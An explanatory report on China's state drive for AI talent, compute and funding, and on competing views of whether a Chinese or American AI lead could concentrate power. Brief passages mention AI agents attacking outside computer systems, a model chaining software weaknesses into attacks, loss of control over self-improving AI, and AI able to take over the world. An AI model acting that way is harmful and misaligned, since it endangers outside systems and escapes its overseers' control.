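# China's state drive for AI talent and money, and the fear that it will concentrate power

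## What China's government is trying to do in AI

Artificial intelligence has been a stated priority of the Chinese government since July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then officials have put public money into AI companies, offered jobs and housing to researchers abroad if they come to work in China, and planned clusters of data centres in the western provinces. More recently, they have tightened the rules on which people and technologies may leave. Private companies build most of the AI systems. Some observers fear that this mix of state money, recruitment and control could create an imbalance of power that nobody outside China could check. Others see a large country promoting a useful industry. A third group worries about any government or company, including American ones, getting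 too far ahead.

### Who decides

The Communist Party sets the direction and the government carries it out, so closely that it makes sense to treat the two as one actor, the party-state. Five-year plans follow this order. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee approved a list of priorities for 2026 to 2030. The national legislature then used that list to draw up the detailed plan for its session in March 2026, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

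The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, issues the national AI programmes and reviews their progress. At a meeting on 16 October 2026, the council called for computing capacity and electricity supply to grow together and for stronger risk assessment, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026).

The ministries under the cabinet divide the work, and their roles have changed since 2017. The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge then. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* describes an implementation office that the ministry led, with 15 other agencies taking part. The current programme puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, in charge of overall coordination. That fits a change of aim, from AI research to the use of AI across the whole economy.

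The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals directly with companies. It works on technical standards, promotes AI in factories and pushes for domestic chips. Its officials also speak for the National AI Fund, a 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) state investment fund set up in January 2025.

The Finance Ministry manages the central budget, but the China analyst Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that it has little direct involvement in AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, vets chatbots before companies may offer them to the public. The Commerce Ministry handles exports. In October 2026, it and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of restricted exports. The draft covers large models, AI agents and computing clusters but exempts technology that developers have already made public,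 according to *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

Provinces and cities decide a great deal on their own. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes them as competing to attract talent and to invest in the sectors that Beijing favours. Much of that investment runs through government guidance funds, which officials start with public money to draw other capital into chosen industries. A company seeking state support may therefore deal with a city government long before it deals with a ministry.

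### From the 2017 plan to the 2026–2030 plan

China's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three stages. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the leading countries and have a "core" AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to lead in some technologies, with a core industry above 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary AI innovation centre, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan. The plan also lists weaknesses, including high-end chips, basic theory and a supply of top researchers that fell far short of demand. Under the plan, the market was to lead and companies were to choose the technical path.

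Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Money was plentiful, and the Carnegie Endowment puts China's share of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017 at 48 per cent.

**2020–2021.** Regulators then cracked down on technology companies. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, days before it was due. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, and that July they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. These actions were not AI policy, but they put pressure on companies that were among those with the engineers, data and cash to build AI. Investors also learned that the party-state would accept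 large private-sector losses to get its way.

In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text to predict and produce more of it. Chinese companies hurried to build their own, and Beijing's first rules for such services took effect in August 2023. The United States had barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so Chinese developers were trying to catch up after losing their best source of hardware.

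In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. It also published the model's trained parameters. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors doubted that good models needed so many of its chips. In February Xi Jinping, the Party leader, met private entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder and Jack Ma of Alibaba, whose companies had been hit hardest by the crackdown.

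The State Council set out the "AI Plus" programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), dated 21 August and published on 26 August. It called for AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The programme aims for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, not how capable the models are. They are also looser than they sound, because the State Council counts AI-equipped phones, computers and cars among the devices, so ordinary replacement of old phones would raise the figure considerably.

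China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes the plan as steering companies as well as officials, because the industries in it get preferential finance and policy support. The planners call for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology. They want a larger role for state capital and for the Party inside companies, but they also expect companies to lead innovation. On AI, they want to improve domestic chips, study the feasibility of very large computing clusters and explore paths towards general AI, meaning systems that could handle most kinds of intellectual work.

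In October 2026, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued 19 tasks for technology-led growth. One task is to fully implement AI Plus and supply computing power, algorithms and data to match, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026).

China's AI industry looks well ahead of its 2017 targets. In Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), an MIIT official put its size in December 2026 above the 1 trillion yuan targeted for 2030, with more than 6,600 companies. But an MIIT vice minister had already given 1.2 trillion yuan as the expected figure for 2025, according to ECNS's *Chinese AI firms top 6,000 in 2025* (2026), so either growth was slow in 2026 or the ministry was reusing an old estimate. The total in yuan also doesn't show how good the models are, and the 2030 goal of world leadership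 depends on their quality.

### The companies

Eight developers account for most of the Chinese models that people outside the country have heard of.

| Developer | Founder and ownership | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | Jack Ma and partners founded it in 1999; its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen |
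| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming founded it in 2012; founders, staff and international investors own it privately | Doubao |
| Tencent | Ma Huateng and partners founded it in 1998; its shares trade in Hong Kong | Hunyuan |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin and partners founded it in 2023; Alibaba is a large investor | Kimi |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019; its shares trade in Hong Kong | GLM |
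| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, founded it in 2021; its shares trade in Hong Kong | MiniMax, Hailuo |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft, founded it in 2023; private and state-backed investors own shares | Step |

Private founders started nearly all of these companies, though Zhipu grew out of a public university. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can fund AI with revenue from shopping, advertising and games. The younger companies depend far more on outside investors. Some of them, including Zhipu and StepFun, have taken money from funds owned by city governments. Share ownership only partly determines who controls a company, as the government's treatment of Alibaba in 2021 showed.

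Most of the eight have published open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1. The weights are the parameters a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and keep it, whatever the developer or its government later decides. ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's computers, so a customer whom OpenAI cuts off can no longer use it.

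### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The term is relative, so a model that belonged to the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable today, and a developer that wants to stay there has to keep spending. Building one takes compute, researchers and money. (Chinese planners add data, and have set up a network of cities for labelling it.)

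Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. It requires specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. The party-state has much more control over the electricity and buildings than over the chips. China has about twice the energy capacity of the United States, according to a figure Yu cites, and under a 2022 national project planners have placed data-centre clusters in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. Officials also guarantee buyers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, through procurement rules and informal guidance to state-linked data centres. But they cannot produce a leading chip by decree, and Yu notes that imported chips still dominate the top end of the market. CRS likewise lists semiconductors among the goods for which China still depends on the United States, Europe and Japan.

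MIIT put China's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops in January 2026, according to ECNS. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. A national total like this combines good and mediocre chips across many sites, but training a frontier model takes thousands of good chips working together.

Researchers are the next hardest to secure. China has opened university departments, raised student quotas and put AI into the school curriculum. A government can also run talent programmes, state schemes that offer researchers abroad money, posts or housing. But relatively few people have trained a very large model and know what goes wrong, and they learn this mostly inside companies. They can choose their employer and often their country. The State Council seems to recognise this, since AI Plus encourages companies to use shares and stock options to attract and keep them.

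Money is easier for a state to supply than chips or talent. The party-state can start funds, press state banks to lend and waive taxes within months, but the results depend on the other two inputs. A city fund can pay for a data centre but not for chips that their makers are barred from shipping to China, and a generous grant will not give a young team the experience it lacks. The size of an announced fund or grant is therefore a poor guide to how close China is to the frontier.

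### Two meanings of power concentration

Power concentration means a state or a small group gains power that others can no longer check. People who worry about AI in China use the phrase for two dangers.

AI could give one state power over others. If a country's AI could find weaknesses in foreign power grids, banks and military networks much faster than the engineers there could repair them, its government could threaten to shut those systems down, and its rivals could not make a comparable threat in return. China's planners connect AI with national strength. In a 2017 plan, translated by DigiChina, they called for a "first-mover advantage" and for AI to support military command and decision-making. American officials have similar ambitions.

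The other danger is that AI could strengthen a government's control over its own people. A government that wants to silence its critics needs a great many people to read messages, watch cameras and write reports, and some of them will be slow, sympathetic or corrupt. If AI does the reading and watching, the leadership needs fewer of these people and has less reason to fear their refusal. The official texts give some ground for concern here too. The 2017 plan says AI will "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to maintain social stability, and the State Council wants AI used in public-security early warning and in policing online information. These passages appear among many others on hospitals, schools and farming. They are evidence of what the government intends, but they don't show how well any of it works.

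The two dangers could arise separately. A government could tighten its control at home with AI that is years behind the best, because matching faces and sorting messages do not require a frontier model. A country could also gain a commanding lead over its rivals while its own courts, press and elections kept working, though it is uncertain whether they would survive the government having so much power.

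## The view that a Chinese lead in AI could become lasting power over other states

The worry is older than today's rivalry over AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one AI project, in any country, got so far ahead that it could impose its will on every rival. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and he thought it would depend mainly on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably have no competitor at the same stage. If that took years, several projects might reach that level at about the same time.

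Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put China at the centre of the argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that whichever country led at that point would gain an enormous military advantage. He therefore wanted American labs to guard their secrets far better against Chinese spies, and expected the US government to eventually take charge of the work.

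The best-known advocate of this view is now Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published an essay on this in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These commercial interests are a reason to examine each step of his argument closely. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, share much of the fear but argue for a different response, deterrence, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

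### The argument in five premises

These writers don't set the argument out in one place. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI gives the state that has it economic and military power.
2. A lead in AI can grow by itself, because AI helps to build better AI.
3. China's party-state can direct money and people towards such a lead, and no court, newspaper or election can stop it.
4. Outsiders cannot see how far it has got.
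5. Once one state was far enough ahead, the others could not easily undo the result.

If all five hold, a Chinese lead could become lasting power over other states, and other governments would have to act before they were sure the lead existed.

### From AI to power

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls AI "likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power" for any country. He pictures advanced AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Its owner could put 10 million of them on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He suggests that a state three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but gives no calculation for the three years. He also thinks there is little time. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January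 that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress kept its pace, though he called that uncertain.

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm a rival with better drones or wreck its power grid with a cyberweapon, but the rival would still have its nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", nuclear deterrence would also fail, perhaps because AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or because a missile defence could stop any retaliation. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that AI "may" or "could" make these capabilities possible, and they don't claim that anyone knows how to build them.

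Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. A government could also deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks.

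In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, but does not show, that a better model would lead to military domination. He asks why Amodei's account leaves out factories, energy, engineers, minerals, alliances and logistics. Defenders can reply that AI would speed up many of these too, but even a perfect missile design needs a factory, which takes time to build. The premise is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks, where a state can use new software immediately, and least convincing for the strategic monopoly, which would require a lot of new hardware that rivals might notice.

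### How a lead might grow

Hendrycks and his co-authors give the clearest account of the mechanism. They imagine a developer that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and runs 10,000 copies of it, in theory the equivalent of a million researchers. They assume a much smaller gain, a tenfold speed-up overall, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. They call this process an intelligence recursion, though most other writers call it recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the first developer to achieve it might keep its advantage for years or even indefinitely, but they also warn that it would probably lose control of the process.

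Anthropic's version of the argument starts with compute, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and so get more out of each chip. This cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement is already starting across the industry, but that claim needs separate evidence.

A lead in AI can grow without lasting. Suppose AI progress becomes ten times faster in two countries, but a year later in one than in the other. By the time the second country speeds up, the leader has made what would be ten years of progress at today's pace. But the second country is only a year behind, and it will catch up if progress levels off. To make its lead last, the leader would have to use that year to shut its rival out, by sabotage, by force or by taking control of something the rival needs.

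Copying makes it harder for a lead to last. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese labs can do that to an American leader, American companies could try it on a Chinese leader. A Chinese lead would then last only if China hid its best models or advanced too fast for anyone to catch up. Chinese developers have so far published many of their models, though Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep the best ones to themselves.

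### Why a state's lead worries them more than a company's

If the party-state controlled the leading AI, the same leadership would also command the army, the police and the regulators, so nobody inside the country could easily force it to stop. A company that got far ahead in AI would have no army, and its customers could leave, its staff could resign, and a government could regulate it or break it up. The crackdown on Alibaba and other technology companies in 2020 and 2021 gives this contrast some support.

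Anthropic also warns that AI may free authoritarian governments from depending on human enforcers. Leaders with less to fear from their own officials, soldiers and public could pursue a costly or dangerous foreign policy for longer.

Amodei thinks companies can be dangerous too, and he sees the difference between them and governments as one of degree. He mentions the East India Company, a business that took on the powers of a state, and doubts that anyone can safely entrust advanced AI entirely to governments or companies.

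He and Anthropic mostly assume that the party-state can direct money and people, though Anthropic's own evidence partly undercuts this assumption. The company points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, then says that Chinese labs still lack the chips, revenue and capital to compete. On that account, control over money hasn't given China a lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors barely rely on the assumption, because they expect any state to fear any rival that pulls ahead.

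### Why secrecy is a danger in itself

If American officials knew their country was a year ahead, they could let companies spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be in front. But if their estimates ranged from a year ahead to six months behind, the same six months would look like a gamble, even if the true lead was still a year. Chinese officials have the same problem when they assess American labs.

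People who hold this view therefore consider secrecy dangerous even if the hidden programme turns out to be mediocre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a treaty to halt AI development to fail without verification, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They also recall that fear of a rival's future strength has led sensible people to consider preventive action. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

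Fear of falling behind also changes how much risk a government will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors think officials in an AI race could accept a more than ten per cent chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

Satellites can spot a large computing site, and the same paper assumes that China would easily see an American one. Satellite images don't show how good the models inside are. The claim that outsiders cannot see how far China has got is therefore too strong in general, but it holds for the quality of the models, which matters most to a nervous rival.

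### Whether the result could be undone

These warnings are strongly worded but hedged. Amodei writes of "potentially permanent" autocratic repression. The abstract of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists AI-enabled global totalitarianism among the possible results of misuse by large actors. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that AI surveillance "might" support an unshakable totalitarian regime, and that a state with a strategic monopoly could decide its rivals' fate.

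Anthropic, by contrast, dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. In such a contest, a country that falls behind can recover. The two positions are compatible if a country can catch up only until a rival gets far enough ahead, but Anthropic doesn't say how far that is.

This is the weakest of the five premises, because no country has ever held such a lead. In the nearest precedent, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it neither stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb nor gained control of world politics. AI could be different if it helped its owner prevent others from catching up, which the atomic bomb alone did not do, but this remains a conjecture.

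### What they propose

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, asked the Senate for as large a lead as possible. The main tool is export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that when Washington moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also wants action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in data centres abroad, which the export rules do not cover.

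Amodei would build a coalition of democracies around these controls. Members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, and other countries could join if they met the same standards. Anthropic thinks a long lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also support limits on chips, but they don't think one side can safely pull far ahead. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they claim partly exists already. Any state that bids for total dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. To keep this from turning into a war, governments would spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres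 far from cities and let other states see some of what happens inside them.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the idea because they think China would attack such a project rather than accept permanent inferiority.

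The same objection may apply to Anthropic's plan. The company expects an overwhelming American advantage to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". But if AI research does speed up tenfold, a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal 10 to 20 years of progress at today's pace. Chinese officials would have trouble telling such a lead apart from a bid for dominance. The plan looks much safer if progress is slow, though the lead would then be less valuable.

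Amodei once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that people were "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down anyway, after the summer's advances and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among democracies, then seeking whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rules out a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Export controls are meant to stop China from using the delay to overtake.

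Others who want America to stay ahead don't accept this. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sides with Trump. But a slower leader can keep its lead if its rival depends on copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that if American companies hold back each new model for six months, Chinese labs also wait six months longer for something to learn from.

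China's commerce ministry dismissed the September plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci thinks Amodei made that response likely by calling China a "grave danger" in an essay that also asked for its cooperation. Amodei is betting that Beijing will negotiate more seriously from a weak position, but Beijing could equally conclude that Washington wants the talks to keep it weak.

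### Does the argument apply to the United States too?

Most of the argument for this view also applies to an American lead. If AI turns into power, a lead can grow and the result is hard to undo, then an American lead could become lasting power too. Secrecy isn't unique to China either. Amodei wants evaluators inside American companies because outsiders cannot otherwise check what those companies do.

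Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, has the reverse fear, that Anthropic will control the most advanced AI forever. He compared that future to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The comparison is abhorrent, as ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* says, but the worry behind it is close to Amodei's. Liu's remedy is to publish powerful models so that everyone can have them.

China still differs in having no courts, free press or elections that could restrain the government. The difference is serious, but Amodei himself warns that AI could give someone enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". He wants new laws to prevent this, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and limits on buying citizens' data in bulk. His preference for an American lead therefore depends partly on protections he was still asking for in June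 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track migrants. It concludes that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy in the United States.

Another objection concerns motive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a government can be brutal at home without threatening anyone abroad, so the test should be whether China is aggressive abroad. Anthropic can point to Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, but that falls far short of a plan to dominate other states. Hendrycks and his co-authors avoid the question of motive by arguing that states compete because they cannot be sure of one another, and that a peaceful government may be followed by a less peaceful one. This is a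 better answer, but the same reasoning gives Beijing just as much cause to fear Washington.

The argument also depends on the winning government being able to control its AI. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in January that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in charge of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Chinese leaders would face the same problem, and rushing to get ahead would leave either government less time to solve it.

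## The view that China is catching up and spreading AI through its economy

Chinese officials describe the contest very differently from Amodei. They say that American restrictions forced China to build its own technology, that AI will make the economy more productive, and that the United States is the country trying to monopolise AI. Some foreign analysts agree about productivity. They read Chinese AI policy as industrial policy, meant to get AI into use across the economy, and doubt that the leadership is racing anyone to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field). Officials have reason to present their motives favourably, so the analysts' reading of what the government has funded and built deserves more weight.

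### Beijing's account

Officials present self-reliance as an answer to foreign pressure. In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council backs Chinese AI chips, the software that runs on them and very large computing clusters. The American chip restrictions of 2022 made all of these more urgent, but the ambition goes back to the 2017 plan.

The state newspaper China Daily makes an economic case for AI, saying it cuts costs and raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

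The adoption targets fit this aim. The State Council has set goals of 70 per cent for 2027 and 90 per cent for 2030. It also wants China to have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and smart society by 2035, but gives no figure for that goal. It tells officials to put AI into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to assess the risk to employment. Plans for single sectors have followed. In CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials plan to select 1,000 benchmark companies and want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing.

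Beijing repeats the charge of monopoly in its diplomacy. The State Council calls AI an "international public good" and promises to help poorer countries develop their own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that he called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai a year later. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, doubts in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that anyone can govern AI risks globally unless both the US and China take part.

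Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes the speech as his biggest on AI. He urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some listeners took as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases.

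Beijing has recently extended its accusation of monopoly to American bans on distillation. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer describes a new Chinese argument that these bans are unfair trade and a bid for technological hegemony.

Some of the evidence for this charge comes from American officials. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, begins by stating that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Beijing's claim to be different is harder to accept. Openness suits a country that is behind and wants customers, Chinese models often censor sensitive political topics, and Beijing is planning its own export limits.

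### Why outside analysts see industrial policy

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Party has long judged a technology by what it can do for economic, political and social goals five years ahead. The AI Plus opinions fit that habit and do not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though planners do mention AGI in the 2026–2030 plan. Transformer also finds no concerted government move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

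Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for general AI. They write that most of the government's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards general AI but probably not enough to get there. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo said that some people in China are interested in general AI, but that the idea does not drive Party policy or local governments' investments.

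Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese developers are racing towards efficiency, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the resources the industry lacks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly argues that spreading AI makes better use of China's strong factories, plentiful industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers than building ever larger models. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will produce general AI. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, both think general AI would need a body that can act on the physical world.

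In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shift the balance of power between countries over decades. He says the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology through many industries, even if another country invented it. On his account, the United States overtook its rivals a century ago because it had a broad base of ordinary engineers, while Germany led in chemical research. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. If he is right about both, spreading AI through the economy is a sensible goal for Beijing, but one it may be poorly placed to reach.

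Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the argument furthest in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He argues that many of those who tell it gain investment, contracts or lighter regulation from it. In an early example reported by Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

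Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling if Chinese leaders came to believe Washington was racing for dominance and decided they had to race too.

These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the piece in The Wire China. Someone who profits from a claim may still be right about it. Altman's pitch shows that American fears went beyond the evidence in 2017, but it doesn't establish what Chinese leaders want in 2026.

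### Qian's case against the fear of losing

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, published a ChinaTalk article about people who answer every proposal to slow or regulate American AI with "but China". She examines six perceptions behind that answer. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its outputs (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through an economy). She asks whether any of these factors would let China overtake the United States during an American slowdown.

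**Talent.** People who expect a Chinese surge point to returning researchers, such as the founder of Moonshot AI, and to DeepSeek's home-grown staff. Qian replies that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She says Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and have less compute for trying out ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount.

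The figure of 87 is good evidence against a mass return, but it leaves out young researchers who never go to the United States. A small staff can also be a sign of efficiency, given how good DeepSeek's models are.

China has a much larger electricity supply than the United States, but Qian points out that it has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither point matters much for AI, since a government could give data centres priority however much the average household uses. Her better argument is that power is useless without advanced chips and memory, and China is far behind in both. Cheap electricity helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it can't replace better ones.

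China's surveillance of more than a billion citizens gives it less of an advantage in AI training data than many people assume. Qian points out that developers rely mostly on the public internet for the first stage of training, and only about 1.1 per cent of it is in Chinese. Big Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data. The second stage, post-training, needs specialised material such as expert answers and practice tasks. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that this stage took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55 per cent by late 2026. China's industry for making post-training material is young, and surveillance footage is a poor substitute.

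Qian traces the other three perceptions to the same reasoning. In this view, the United States is good at frontier AI and China is good at something else, so a slowdown would take away the United States' only advantage. She objects that being good at something else does little to advance frontier AI. She adds that the claims about China's strengths are often wrong, because people mistake a government plan for an achievement or assume that a few striking examples represent the whole country.

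The evidence on these three is mixed. Chinese open-weight models are popular. Trivium China reports that roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, were built on Chinese ones. But Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of the business strategies of the companies behind these models uncertain.

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China "may already be years ahead" in putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Consumer figures lend this some support. A Guardian commentary, as summarised in Actualno's *Глас от Пекин*, reports that 80 per cent of people in China use AI at least once a week, against 54 per cent in the United States. ByteDance's Doubao assistant had 419 million monthly users in China in September 2026. But these figures mostly count people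 chatting with an app, so they are weak evidence of whether AI has improved factories or hospitals.

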